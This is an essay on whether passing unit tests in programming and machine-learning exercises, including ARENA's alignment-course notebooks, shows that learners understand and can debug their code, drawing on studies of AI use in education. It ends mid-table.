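Bergh and Vassar also found that students who had used ChatGPT for the programming tasks did worse when questioned afterwards. All the students answered ten open questions about general concepts and about details of the code they had submitted, without being able to see it. The ChatGPT users scored 41%, and the others scored 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten about equally little, so the gap arose while they were working. The ChatGPT users regarded only 45% of the submitted code as their own, compared with 81% in the other group. Some of the gap may be unsurprising, since people remember fewer details of code that they didn't write. The questions don't show whether these students would have done worse at writing a new program.

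The largest randomised trial comes from school mathematics. According to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, almost 1,000 secondary pupils in Türkiye practised with unrestricted GPT-4, with a version set up as a tutor, or without AI. Unrestricted access raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by about 17% on an exam taken without AI in the same session. The tutor version raised practice scores even more and didn't lower exam scores.

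Other studies found no harm. Bergh and Vassar cite a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which an AI code generator helped beginners write better Python without significantly affecting what they retained, either immediately or a week later. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which one group of students got an AI tutor earlier than the other. Homework scores rose for whichever group had the tutor, but exam scores didn't.

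Maier and colleagues combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants in total. On average, learners with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the effect could be zero. The AI group scored 0.76 standard deviations higher in studies that let it keep using AI during the exam, but this mostly shows what people can do with AI available. In studies that didn't, which are the relevant ones for understanding, the AI group scored 0.06 lower. The interval from −0.36 to 0.24 is compatible with a moderate loss or a small gain.

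Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from access to AI. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT and other AI tools. On an immediate test without AI, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.068). The first result may be somewhat too high, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often in that session, though nobody broke them in the second. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking the rules reduced the first effect to 0.15 standard deviations.

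Contractor and Reyes also kept study time the same for both groups. Outside the laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner, so they may learn less overall even if AI helps them learn more per minute.

The students' chat logs help explain why the experiments disagree. Of those who used AI, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% had it do the work. The rest mainly did both. Students who had AI do the work handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of the students without AI. When they wrote another essay a week later without help, the advantage was gone. The students who had asked for explanations still did better on the test. Here too, the students chose how to use AI, but Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor. In four, this raised later test scores by 0.13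 to 0.78 standard deviations.

Most of the evidence therefore fits the view that students learn less when AI produces the answer, but nearly as much, or even more, when it explains. A unit test gives the same result in both cases.

There is very little direct evidence from machine-learning courses. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) reports on a course that allowed students to use AI. Its first assignment was on gradient-based optimisation, the method used to train neural networks. The study found no linear relationship between students' reported AI use and their homework or quiz scores. With only 14 students, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant.

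### Homework and exam scores since 2022

If more students have AI do their homework, homework scores should become a worse predictor of exam scores. The best test would follow one unchanged course from before 2022 to the present. Michigan State University's introductory statistics course comes close, having barely changed since 2018. CAUSE's *Student (un)achievement since the advent of AI*, a poster on a website for statistics teachers, plots its students' homework scores against their final course percentages for semesters from before 2020 to 2026. The presenters call the trend "not good". Paper exams make up 65% of the course percentage, but homework makes up 25%, so the two figures would be related even if homework scores didn't predict exam scores.

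Racovan and colleagues have programming data covering a longer period. They ran Argus on six spring semesters of the Purdue course, all with the same instructor and similar exams, and correlated each student's average score for signs of AI use with their exam results.

| Spring semester | Average score for signs of AI use | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | about 0 |
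| 2023 | 2.0 | about 0 |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

In 2026, students the staff flagged averaged 62% on the exams, compared with 74% for the rest. Students with a single flagged assignment averaged 69%, and those with eight or more averaged 54%. Part of the trend is a statistical effect, since a score that is near zero for almost everyone can't correlate strongly with anything. It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused, because weaker students may turn to AI more often. The cause matters less for judging what a pass shows, because either way, some students who handed in working programs had much more trouble writing similar ones in an exam.

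In some mathematics courses, homework scores now hardly distinguish between students. Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, examined eleven classes at Wenzhou-Kean University in China in 2025. In the two multivariable calculus classes, students averaged 97% and 99% on homework but 53% and 57% on the supervised final. The correlations between homework and final scores were 0.39 and 0.27 in those classes, 0.41 and 0.55 in the two business calculus classes, and between −0.18 and 0.52 in the seven linear algebra classes.

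Wang and colleagues interpret the correlation of −0.18 as a sign that diligent users of AI learned less, but in a class of 25 to 30 students a value that close to zero could easily be due to chance. They also have no data from before 2022. Correlations tend to be weak whenever nearly everyone gets full marks, whatever the reason. Their comparison of homework formats is more useful for notebooks. Classes that handed in handwritten solutions showed much the same gap as classes that worked online, which suggests that making learners retype an answer instead of pasting it wouldn't help much.

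A high exam score, like a high homework score, can reflect copying or AI use rather than understanding. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses a publicised case in which 54 of 59 students scored above 90 on the midterm. Their marks on the final ranged from 0 to 95, and the correlation between the two exams was only 0.06. At least 95% of simulations of a class without outside help produced a higher correlation.

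Evidence from larger datasets is consistent with this but less direct. Fortune (2026) reports on research covering 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils, in which adopting AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut the time spent by 30%, while monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. Contractor and Reyes cite work on Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues, who found that the loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other pupils scored equally well in exams.

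Grades have also risen most in courses where AI can do the work. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, analysed the marks of more than 500,000 students at a Texas university. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* reports that the share of A grades in the courses most exposed to AI rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level. Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026) reports that grades rose more in courses that weight homework more than exams.

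*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns against attributing the whole gap between assignments and exams to AI, because the two also differ in format, timing and stakes. A student who has never used AI may be able to write an attention layer in an hour at home with the PyTorch documentation open, but fail to write one on paper in 15 minutes.

### What courses ask of learners

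Courses that have students build language models now give them rules for using AI. NYU adopted CS336's rules along with its assignment. Students may ask a chatbot low-level programming questions or general questions about language models, but they may not have it solve the problems. Both courses also strongly encourage students to turn off AI autocompletion, because staff have found that using it makes engaging deeply with the material much harder. Ordinary autocompletion, which only finishes function names, is fine.

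The distinction makes sense given the experiments. A student who asks what `keepdim=True` does gets an explanation and still has to write the function. Autocompletion may fill in the rest of the line after the student types `return`, so the student never has to decide what belongs there.

Warner likewise tells learners to turn off code completion, since it can probably solve his exercises. Each exercise comes with a prompt that learners who get stuck can paste into ChatGPT or Claude. It instructs the chatbot to guide them with questions instead of giving the solution. The trial in Türkiye supports this idea, but its tutor gave hints that teachers had prepared, and a general instruction to ask questions may not work as well. Learners can also easily get around the prompt by asking for the answer in a new chat or opening the folder with the reference solutions.

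Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies suggest how well people follow such rules without supervision. In the first, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter instructions, about 25% did. Shen and Tamkin confirmed that the group without AI had worked without it only after they moved to another recruitment platform, where they could watch screen recordings. The participants were paid workers asked to work quickly, so the percentages may not apply to people who have chosen to study alignment. But ARENA doesn't record its online learners' screens, and a finished notebook doesn't show whether its author followed the rules.

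## Whether learners understand the code they have written

Learners who write a function without copying it or using AI may still not understand it. How often this happens depends partly on what counts as understanding, since someone can work out what an attention head returns without knowing what the head is for.

### Tracing, explaining, predicting and applying

Tracing code means working out by hand what it does with a given input. Suppose the second token of a text has an attention score of 0 for the first token and 1.1 for itself, and the values of the two tokens are the single numbers 4 and 8. The exponentials of the scores are 1 and about 3, so the weights are about 0.25 and 0.75, and the weighted average is about 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7. A learner can do this by following the code line by line, without knowing why a model would compute this average.

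Explaining the purpose of code requires more. In ARENA's exercise on indirect object identification, the learner's function subtracts the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". A researcher could also just look at the probability of "Mary", which is easier to interpret. The reason not to lies in softmax, which turns each logit l into a probability. It divides the exponentials for both names by the same total, so the total cancels out:

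log(p(Mary) / p(John)) = l(Mary) − l(John)

The logit difference depends only on how likely one name is relative to the other, whereas the probability of "Mary" also depends on every other token. If the logits for "Mary" and "John" are 3 and 1, their exponentials are 20.1 and 2.7. If the exponentials for all other tokens add up to 17.2, "Mary" has a probability of 50%. Suppose a researcher changes something inside the model that makes words like "the" more likely, and the sum for the other tokens rises to 77.2. The probability of "Mary" falls to 20%, but "Mary" is still 7.4 times as likely as "John". A researcher who measured only the probability of "Mary" might wrongly conclude that the change had damaged the model's ability to tell the names apart.

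A learner who understands a piece of code can predict what would happen if the code or its input were different. If every query in the attention example doubled in size, the scores would become 0 and 2.2, the weights 0.1 and 0.9, and the output 7.6. Someone who understands attention can tell without calculating that larger queries shift weight toward the token with the highest score, and that adding 5 to every logit would leave the logit difference unchanged.

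Finally, a learner may be able to apply the idea to a new case. For example, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The logit difference can measure this preference too, but the learner has to notice that it applies and choose the two tokens. ARENA's exercise specifies both the metric and the tokens.

A unit test doesn't ask for any of these abilities. The third premise is that a learner can't write code that passes without them.

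### What building a GPT-2 shows

In a guide for newcomers to interpretability, Neel Nanda recommended coding and training a tiny GPT-2 as a good but hard exercise. He wrote that anyone who can do it basically fully understands the transformer architecture.

There are good reasons for this view. Someone who starts with an empty file has to know that the model needs information about each token's position, that the mask goes before the softmax, that each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, and that the targets are the inputs shifted by one token. When the model doesn't learn, they have to work out which of these parts is wrong. *Building Machine Learning Systems from First Principles* (Reddi, 2026) describes TinyTorch, a course based on the same idea, in which students build a small version of PyTorch. Reddi points to decades of computer science courses in which students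 learned how compilers and operating systems work by writing simple ones.

Research on beginners gives some support to the view that students understand the code they write. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) cites findings that students tend to be able to trace and explain code before they can write similar code. But it also cites a study of university students who produced working programs while unsure about their own code and the concepts behind it. An older study followed two students for a semester. Both wrote original programs that gave correct results while having a fundamental misconception the whole time.

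Nanda's claim is about the architecture, not why a trained model behaves as it does. It is also about people who can do the whole task, and learners doing guided exercises skip much of it. Nanda later made a tutorial with a template notebook and tests, where learners also end up with their own GPT-2.

Stanford's *CS 224N Winter 2026 Assignment 3* (2026), from a course on language processing, shows how much help such a template gives. Students write four components in a fixed order, because each depends on the ones before it. The file already contains the classes, including `CausalAttention`, so a student is unlikely to forget that the attention has to be causal. The staff also supply the weight initialization code and most of the training program. Each component has its own test, so a failed test probably means a mistake in the lines the student has just written.

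The student still has to turn each description into working code, which can be difficult, but the template already divides the model into functions, as in ARENA. A learner who completes every function in such a template has built a GPT-2, but may not be able to build one from an empty file. Giving them an empty file a few weeks later would be a fair test of whether Nanda's claim applies to them.

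### Questions about learners' own code

Researchers in programming education have tested the third premise more directly, by asking students about programs they have just written. In 2021, Lehtinen and colleagues proposed software that would generate such questions automatically. It would analyse a submitted program for facts such as its variable names and which functions call themselves, and run the program to record facts such as how many times a loop repeats. It would then insert these facts into templates. For example, it would fill in the line number in "How many iterations does the loop starting on line N perform?" and would already have the answer from running the program.

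They suggested asking the questions after a program passes its unit tests, when the student should understand it. To vary the questions, they used the Block Model, which distinguishes between a program's text, its execution and its purpose, at scales from a single element to the whole program. For an attention head, the questions might be which names are variables (text), what shape `scores` has when the texts have five tokens (execution), and why the code replaces some scores with minus infinity (purpose).

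The proposal included no software or data, but it described several likely problems. Students who understand their code may find the questions tiresome. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but not ideal for getting students to explain things to themselves, and open answers were hard to mark automatically at the time. Asking about one subject also draws attention away from others that may matter as much.

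*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) reports a pilot study in an online JavaScript course for working adults in Finland. Some had never programmed, while others had years of experience in the software industry. Of the 146 people who answered the enrolment survey, 125 agreed to take part. After submitting each of three programs, they answered two or three questions about it that the researchers had written by hand, giving each answer in a single line of text. The first program joined the name of a musical note to its pitch, the second printed countdowns for three rockets using nested loops, and the third recorded notes played on an on-screen piano.

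The second column of the table gives the share of correct answers among everyone who answered, and the third gives the share among only those whose program had passed all its tests.

| Question | All | Program passed |
|---|---|---|
| *Note function (82 people)* | | |
| What are the names of the two parameters? | 95% | 99% |
| Where do their values come from on the test page? | 67% | 73% |
| How does returning a value differ from printing it? | 72% | 77% |
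| *Rocket countdown (68 people)* | | |
| What does the outer loop do? | 80% | 80% |
| What does the inner loop do? | 75% | 77% |
| *Piano recorder (33 people)* | | |
| Which parts run when the page opens? | 58% | 63% |
| Which parts run when the user clicks a note? | 79% | 81% |
| How does the program remember the notes? | 91% | 93% |

Roughly a third of the people with working programs failed to explain some part of them. Among people whose note function passed, 27 got at least one of the three questions wrong and 45 got them all right. For the countdown, the figures were 20 and 46. A common mistake was saying that the inner loop printed "Lift off!", when that line was outside the loop.

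The two columns are nearly the same, so passing the tests was only weak evidence that somebody could answer the questions. On the question about where the parameter values come from, 52 of the 55 people who answered correctly had passed the tests (95%), as had 19 of the 27 who didn't (70%). This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for a pass, which would raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.57. The estimate is very uncertain because one question is a crude measure of understanding and only 11 people had failed the tests.

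The answers to the first set of questions also predicted how people did later. Those who had passed the tests and answered every question correctly earned a median of 98% of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for those who had passed but got at least one question wrong (p < 0.001). The all-correct group also attempted more of the exercises at the end of the course, with a median of 75% compared with 33%. The differences after the countdown exercise were in the same direction but much smaller and not statistically significant. Too few people reached the piano exercise for a comparison.

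Previous experience probably explains part of this. People who had taken programming courses before were more likely to answer correctly (r = 0.43), and would also have found the later chapters easier. Some wrong answers may also reflect poor wording rather than poor understanding, since many participants were writing in a foreign language. One wrote that a printed value "can't be accessed". This is literally false, but the participant may have meant that the rest of the program can't use it.

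### Fragile knowledge in a second course

Two years later, *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen, 2023) reported on students with more training. The 291 engineering students at Aalto University had already taken a Python course and were starting a second one, which included the scientific libraries NumPy and SciPy. They wrote a program that averages rainfall figures, ignores negative numbers and text, and stops at −999. They could submit it up to ten times, and only 13 ended with a program that failed a test.

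Software then generated two or three multiple-choice questions about each student's program, and the student could answer each question only once. The course had no final exam, so the researchers compared the answers with the points students earned over the whole course.

| Question | Wrong answers | Median points if right | Median points if wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these are variable names in the program? | 42 of 291 | 5,272 | 5,604 | 0.56 |
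| From which line can the program jump to this error-handling line? | 36 of 243 | 5,366 | 4,228 | 0.011 |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 10 of 291 | 5,348 | 3,941 | 0.006 |

At least one question was answered incorrectly by 79 students (27%). Some of the mistakes were basic. For example, 20 students picked Python keywords, such as `return` or `if`, as variable names. But students who got this question wrong did no worse in the course. Mistakes about the code's execution and purpose were associated with fewer points, although only ten students got the purpose question wrong.

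The 27% of students who made a mistake mostly made only one. These 79 students gave 88 wrong answers, so at most nine of them got more than one question wrong. If the mistakes had fallen on students at random, about 28% would have made at least one. A distinct group of students who understood nothing about their own code would have produced more students with several mistakes. The errors look more like scattered gaps and slips, so the 27% shouldn't be taken as the share of students who didn't understand their programs. However, three easy questions can't reveal much about deeper misunderstandings.

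Learners make more errors on questions about how a program executes than on questions about its text. Lehtinen and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which Java beginners correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the text of their programs but fewer than 50% of those about execution. In a study of JavaScript programs, the share of correct answers ranged from 33% for questions that required tracing to 97% for questions about the text. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) notes that students who repeatedly answer incorrectly also tend to tinker more when writing the program. This fits the suspicion that students can pass tests by trial and error without understanding their code, although weaker students may simply tinker more and also answer more questions incorrectly.

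These students were mostly beginners, and nearly all were writing short programs with loops and conditions. People who have passed ARENA's coding test are unlikely to mistake `return` for a variable. But many are new to attention layers, and the studies show that people can make code work while still unsure about the ideas in it.

### An AI examiner for advanced students

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) is the most recent study, and its students are the closest in programming experience to those on a course like ARENA. It covered 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, who had typically completed 12 to 15 university courses. They could use AI to write their programs, and then had to answer questions about them at a locked workstation with no other software.

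An AI examiner read each student's code and then questioned the student in a written dialogue of up to 16 minutes. It asked three questions about specific lines of the code, making the next question harder after a good answer and easier after a poor one. It could also ask what the code would do with a different input, or how a proposed change would affect it. Students earned 3 out of 5 if they correctly described what the code did but didn't explain why. To earn full marks, they also had to explain the underlying mechanism. A separate AI grader then marked the transcript without direct access to the code.

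The course's automated tests hardly distinguished between the students. In the second exercise, 99% of the examined students scored at least 90 out of 100 on the tests, but their marks in the oral examination ranged from 15 to 93. The correlation between test scores and oral marks was −0.08 in the first exercise and 0.05 in the second, neither significantly different from zero. A pass therefore gave the teachers no useful information about who could explain their code, although with so many full marks, the low correlations don't prove that the tests and the examination measured unrelated things.

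The oral marks correlated with students' average grades in their other courses, at 0.33 to 0.42 depending on the exercise. This suggests that the marks reflect real differences between students, but those could partly be differences in general ability or writing skill. Students who wrote more got higher marks, and taking length into account lowered the correlation for the third exercise from 0.42 to 0.35. No human examiner marked the same students for comparison. Students appealed against only five oral marks, but the teaching assistants upheld all five appeals.

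Two cases show why the examiner assessed understanding separately from authorship. One student's code had strong signs of AI authorship, but the student explained step by step how it passed data through a chain of six commands, and got 92. Another student got 69 after claiming that a loop in their own script continued after a `break` statement, which actually ends the loop.

A single short examination is also a noisy measure. Students' marks on two examinations, each on a different exercise, had a correlation of only 0.31. Sarne and colleagues compare this with a correlation of 0.34 between two five-minute oral examinations that staff gave to every student in a course of 628. Some of the variation is presumably genuine, since a student may understand one program better than another.

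Other recent projects are smaller or measure less. Caniço and Santos, in *Summative Assessment of Program Comprehension in CS1 with Questions About Learners' Code*, gave 18 beginners a multiple-choice test on code they had submitted during the semester, to compare the results with their scores on a code-writing test. *coding-exam* (2026) presents a tool that uses generative AI to turn students' submissions into personal quizzes. Its evaluation found improvements in motivation and perceived understanding, which is not a measure of actual understanding.

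### Written questions

Instructors can use written questions to ask about understanding, without special software. In Stanford's assignment, 20 of the 50 regular points are for written questions about attention and positions, and 30 are for code. Unit tests cover 27 of the coding points, and the other three are for a plot of the training run.

In one written question, learners must find a query that makes an attention head return the average of two tokens' values, when all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A good answer is to add the two tokens' keys and multiply the sum by a large number, such as 10. Those two tokens then score 10 and all the others score 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, each of the two gets 49.9% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens.

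In the next part, students work out how the output changes as the length of one key varies. If that key has length 1.2, the scores are 12 and 10 and the weights are 88% and 12%. At length 0.8 the weights are reversed, so the output changes from mostly one token's value to mostly the other's. Students then design two heads, one for each token, and average their results. A head designed for only one token still gives it 97% of the weight when its key has length 0.8. Students have now worked out one reason for using several heads, though they could have coded them correctly without knowing any reason for them.

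Another question asks students to show that shuffling the tokens merely shuffles the outputs. If a matrix P does the shuffling, the queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV, and

softmax(PQKᵀPᵀ / √d) PV = P softmax(QKᵀ / √d) PᵀPV = P softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

because PᵀP leaves everything in place. Without information about positions, each word would get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Students have to explain why this is a problem and whether position embeddings solve it. A good follow-up would be to ask whether the result also holds for the causal attention in the coding part. It doesn't, because the mask depends on the order of the tokens.

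These questions cover explanation, prediction and application, which the unit tests do not measure. However, students answer them at home, where an AI system can write the answers as easily as the code. The answers are better evidence of understanding when students write them under supervision, or when learners in an ungraded course answer honestly to check themselves.

### Setting attention weights by hand

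In exercises on Transformer Circuits, a website where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, the learner writes the weights of an attention head by hand so that the head does a particular job. Normally, training finds these weights. The researchers developed the exercises to make sure they understood transformers down to individual parameters and weren't "blurring over any confusions".

One task is to make a head that always attends to the previous token. Suppose the model represents position n by the two numbers cos(αn) and sin(αn), which is a point on a circle. The learner can choose a query matrix that rotates this point back by the angle α, so that the query represents position n − 1. If the keys leave the positions as they are, the score for the token at position m is

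cos(αn − α) · cos(αm) + sin(αn − α) · sin(αm) = cos(α(n − 1 − m))

This is highest when m is n − 1, the previous token. Multiplying the queries by a large number then makes the softmax give that token almost all the weight.

Another exercise combines two such heads in successive layers. The first copies some of token 4's numbers into unused places at token 5. The second copies those places from token 5 to token 6. Token 6 now has information from token 4, although neither head looks back more than one token. The learner has to track which part of each token's list of numbers every matrix reads from and writes to.

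A learner who can code attention may have no idea how to start these exercises, because the code is the same whatever the weights are. This makes the exercises a good test of whether someone can apply the idea, but they are harder to mark automatically because many answers are correct. Applying the same rotation to the queries and keys changes the matrices but not the head's behaviour, so comparing the weights with a reference solution would reject valid answers. A test could instead run the head and check which tokens it attends to. As in ARENA, the solutions are on the same page as the exercises.

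### Interviews and manual review

A teacher can also question the learner directly. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes the code interview, in which students explain how their program works, justify their choices or change part of it on the spot. These interviews test both authorship and understanding, and can expose well-disguised copying that similarity detection misses. A task force of the ACM (2026), a professional society for computing, reports that programming courses are adapting to generative AI by moving towards code comprehension and in-person assessment.

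The main drawback is the time it takes. In the course with 628 students, 21 members of staff spent a total of about 180 hours on the two rounds of five-minute examinations, or 17 minutes per student. That is a lot of staff time for a large university course. At the same rate, though, examining the 26 people who completed ARENA's eighth round would take seven or eight hours.

ARENA's participants already talk about their code often, both with their programming partners and with teaching assistants, whom they can call over on Slack. They praised the assistants highly, and one described talking through confusions with them as a favourite part of the programme. But learners usually start these conversations when they notice that they are confused, so someone who passes the test and wrongly believes they understand the code has no reason to ask for help.

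Reddi proposes that software handle 70% to 80% of the assessment in TinyTorch. To catch conceptual errors that the unit tests miss, staff would manually review 20% of submissions in the most important modules, such as the one where students write the code that calculates gradients. Reddi advises teaching assistants to look at design choices, unusual inputs, and the student's analysis of computing time and memory.

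A teacher can learn more about the class than about any one student from a sample like this. If 30 students in a class of 100 have made a conceptual error, a review of 20 randomly chosen submissions should find about six of them. That is enough to show that the explanation or the test needs work, but the other 24 students get no feedback on the error unless the teacher addresses the whole class. Reviewers also see only what the student handed in, so they miss any misunderstanding that hasn't affected the code or written analysis. Reddi acknowledges that TinyTorch's effectiveness as a teaching method still needs testing in classroom studies.

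### ARENA's survey of its participants

The most direct evidence about learners in an alignment course comes from their ratings of their own skills. ARENA surveyed all 26 participants in its eighth round before the first day and again on the last. Participants rated the same skills both times, from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert).

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Building a one-layer transformer from scratch | 6.6 | 9.2 |
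| Identifying circuits (parts of a model that do a particular job) | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Interpretability as a whole | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Using PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 |

Sixteen of the 26 gave themselves a 10 for building the transformer, so the other ten must have averaged just under 8. These large increases show that the participants felt much more capable after five weeks. They also seem to have distinguished between building a model and understanding what goes on inside it, since they rated their skill in interpretability as a whole almost three points lower.

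It is less clear how far their skills improved. Participants' confidence may rest partly on the exercises they completed, so the ratings may not be independent of the test results. If people conclude that they can build a transformer because all their functions passed, they are assuming that a pass shows understanding, and their ratings don't test that assumption. Some participants also reported getting through only about half of the material in the week on transformers and interpretability. Sixteen people were at the top of the scale in the final ratings, which therefore can't show differences between them.

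Studies of other learners suggest that people may misjudge how well they understand their code. The Java beginners who got more than half of the questions about execution wrong were still fairly confident in their answers. In the Finnish JavaScript course, whether people considered themselves beginners did not correlate with how well they explained their code, although their estimated hours of programming experience did (r = 0.37). Sarne and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which novices who struggled while using generative AI finished with an "illusion of competence". ARENA's participants may judge their own understanding more accurately, because they are far more experienced and twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one.

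To correct for errors in the first set of ratings, ARENA asked participants at the end of the programme how accurately they had rated themselves five weeks earlier. Most thought they had been about right, a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought too high. If those who thought their ratings were too low were right, the true improvement was smaller than the change in ratings. This method can't correct the final ratings, because participants hadn't yet had a chance to find out what they couldn't do.

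A short practical test would largely settle whether participants understand the code they have written. On the last day, they could try to build the one-layer transformer from an empty file, without the notebook or AI, and then explain a few lines to a teaching assistant. ARENA could then compare the results with the 16 ratings of 10.

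## Whether a pass shows debugging skill

People who understand code can still be bad at finding faults in it. *Debugging Functional Programs by Interpretation* (2024) quotes a 2005 study by Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, who found that many students with a good understanding of programming don't learn to debug effectively. Researchers who interviewed 21 Java students at seven colleges and universities also found that some good programmers couldn't debug, though most of the good debuggers were good programmers.

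One reason may be that debugging takes extra knowledge. Michaeli and Romeike (2019) cite a classification by Ducassé and Emde, in which someone debugging needs to know the language, what the program does, what it should do, what kinds of bugs exist and which techniques expose them. A learner can complete a notebook of short functions while knowing very little about kinds of bugs or debugging techniques.

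### The steps of debugging

To debug a program, a student has to notice that something is wrong, reproduce the problem, find its cause, explain how the cause produces the symptoms, fix it, and confirm that the fix worked. A test for each function does much of this work for them.

| Step | Function with its own test | Faulty training run |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The test fails | The model learns, but less well than it should |
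| Reproduce | Run the cell again | Train again, for minutes or days |
| Locate | Look at the lines just written | Search the data, model, loss and settings |
| Explain | Left to the learner | Left to the learner |
| Fix | Left to the learner | Left to the learner |
| Confirm | The test passes | Train several times and compare the results |

Suppose a learner applies the softmax in an attention head along the wrong dimension. A test that compares the output with a reference solution fails within a second. The earlier functions have already passed their tests, so the mistake is probably in the five or six lines the learner just wrote. The learner still has to diagnose the mistake and fix it, but can skip the diagnosis by trying changes until the test passes.

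Locating the fault seems to be the hardest step for students. The 21 Java students found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of those they found. *Debugging Functional Programs by Interpretation* also cites a study at several institutions in which students reported that finding bugs was harder than fixing them. If a test has already narrowed the search to a few lines, a pass is weak evidence that the student could find a bug in a whole program.

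### Training runs that fail without an error message

In machine-learning research, programmers often have no failed test from which to start debugging. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that a misconfigured network usually trains anyway but will "silently work a bit worse". For example, a programmer may add mirrored copies of the training images and forget to mirror the labels. The network can still do well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answers for them.

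*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines a silent bug as one that causes wrong results or behaviour without a crash, hang or error message. According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), no universal check can reliably catch all of them. Professional software contains them too. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool for finding errors in training that runs on many processors at once. The tool detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for training large models, and three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed.

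These bugs can take months to find. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* (2021) reports over a month spent on a severe loss of performance caused by a single input that the code had failed to normalise. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a couple of months of confusion over a similar mistake. The accuracy of the system's reward predictor looked fine, so the programmer didn't examine its predictions closely for a long time. A unit test of the normalisation might have exposed either bug in seconds, but someone would have had to think of testing that step.

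### A missing squeeze in reinforcement learning

Spinning Up is OpenAI's free course on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. OpenAI made it partly to prepare people for work on AI safety. One task in the course's *Exercises* contains a silent bug for learners to find.

The program uses an algorithm called DDPG, which trains two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from an action. DDPG trains the critic on batches of steps that the agent took earlier. The target for each step is

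target = r + γ · (1 − d) · q′

Here r is the reward for the step, q′ is the predicted value of what comes next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the episode ended with this step, d is 1 and the second term disappears. Otherwise d is 0. The loss is the average squared difference between the critic's predictions and the targets.

For a batch of 100 steps, the critic's network returns a tensor of shape (100, 1). The correct code removes the extra dimension with `torch.squeeze(q, -1)`, and the faulty code leaves it in. Because the rewards have shape (100), broadcasting then produces a 100-by-100 table. OpenAI's *Solution to Exercise 2.2* explains that the program combines each prediction with the rewards for all the steps in the batch instead of only the reward for the same step.

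A batch of two steps is enough to show the effect. Suppose each step ends an episode and the rewards are 0 and 10, so the correct targets are also 0 and 10.

| Critic's predictions | Correct loss | Loss with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | (0 + 100 + 100 + 0) / 4 = 50 |
| 5 and 5 | (25 + 25) / 2 = 25 | (25 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 25 |

With the bug, perfect predictions have a higher loss than predicting the average for everything. Training therefore pushes the critic towards the average, and the actor, which learns from the critic, gets hardly any information about which actions are good.

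The program still runs to the end. In HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to run, the agent makes some progress because peculiarities of the simulation partly cancel out the errors. According to OpenAI, the agent fails completely in almost every other environment. Someone who tested only on HalfCheetah could easily conclude that the settings needed adjusting.

Separate tests of the critic and the loss might miss this bug, because the critic returns the right numbers and the loss is correct for predictions of the shape its author expected. The error appears only when the two functions are used together. A shape check on the critic would catch it, but only if the test writer knew that (100, 1) was wrong.

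### Checks for a model that trains badly

Karpathy's method is to start with a very simple version of the program, add one thing at a time, and predict the result of each change before running it. If a result is surprising, the latest change is probably the cause. This gives the programmer some of the help that a notebook provides by splitting the work into functions.

Some predictions need only a line of arithmetic. An untrained language model should give every token roughly the same probability, about 1/50,257 for GPT-2's vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so it should start near ln(50,257), or about 10.8. If it starts at 15, the initial weights are probably too large, which makes the model give some arbitrary tokens much higher probability than others.

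The table applies several of Karpathy's checks to a language model and gives an example of an error that each would miss.

| Check | Result if the code is correct | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
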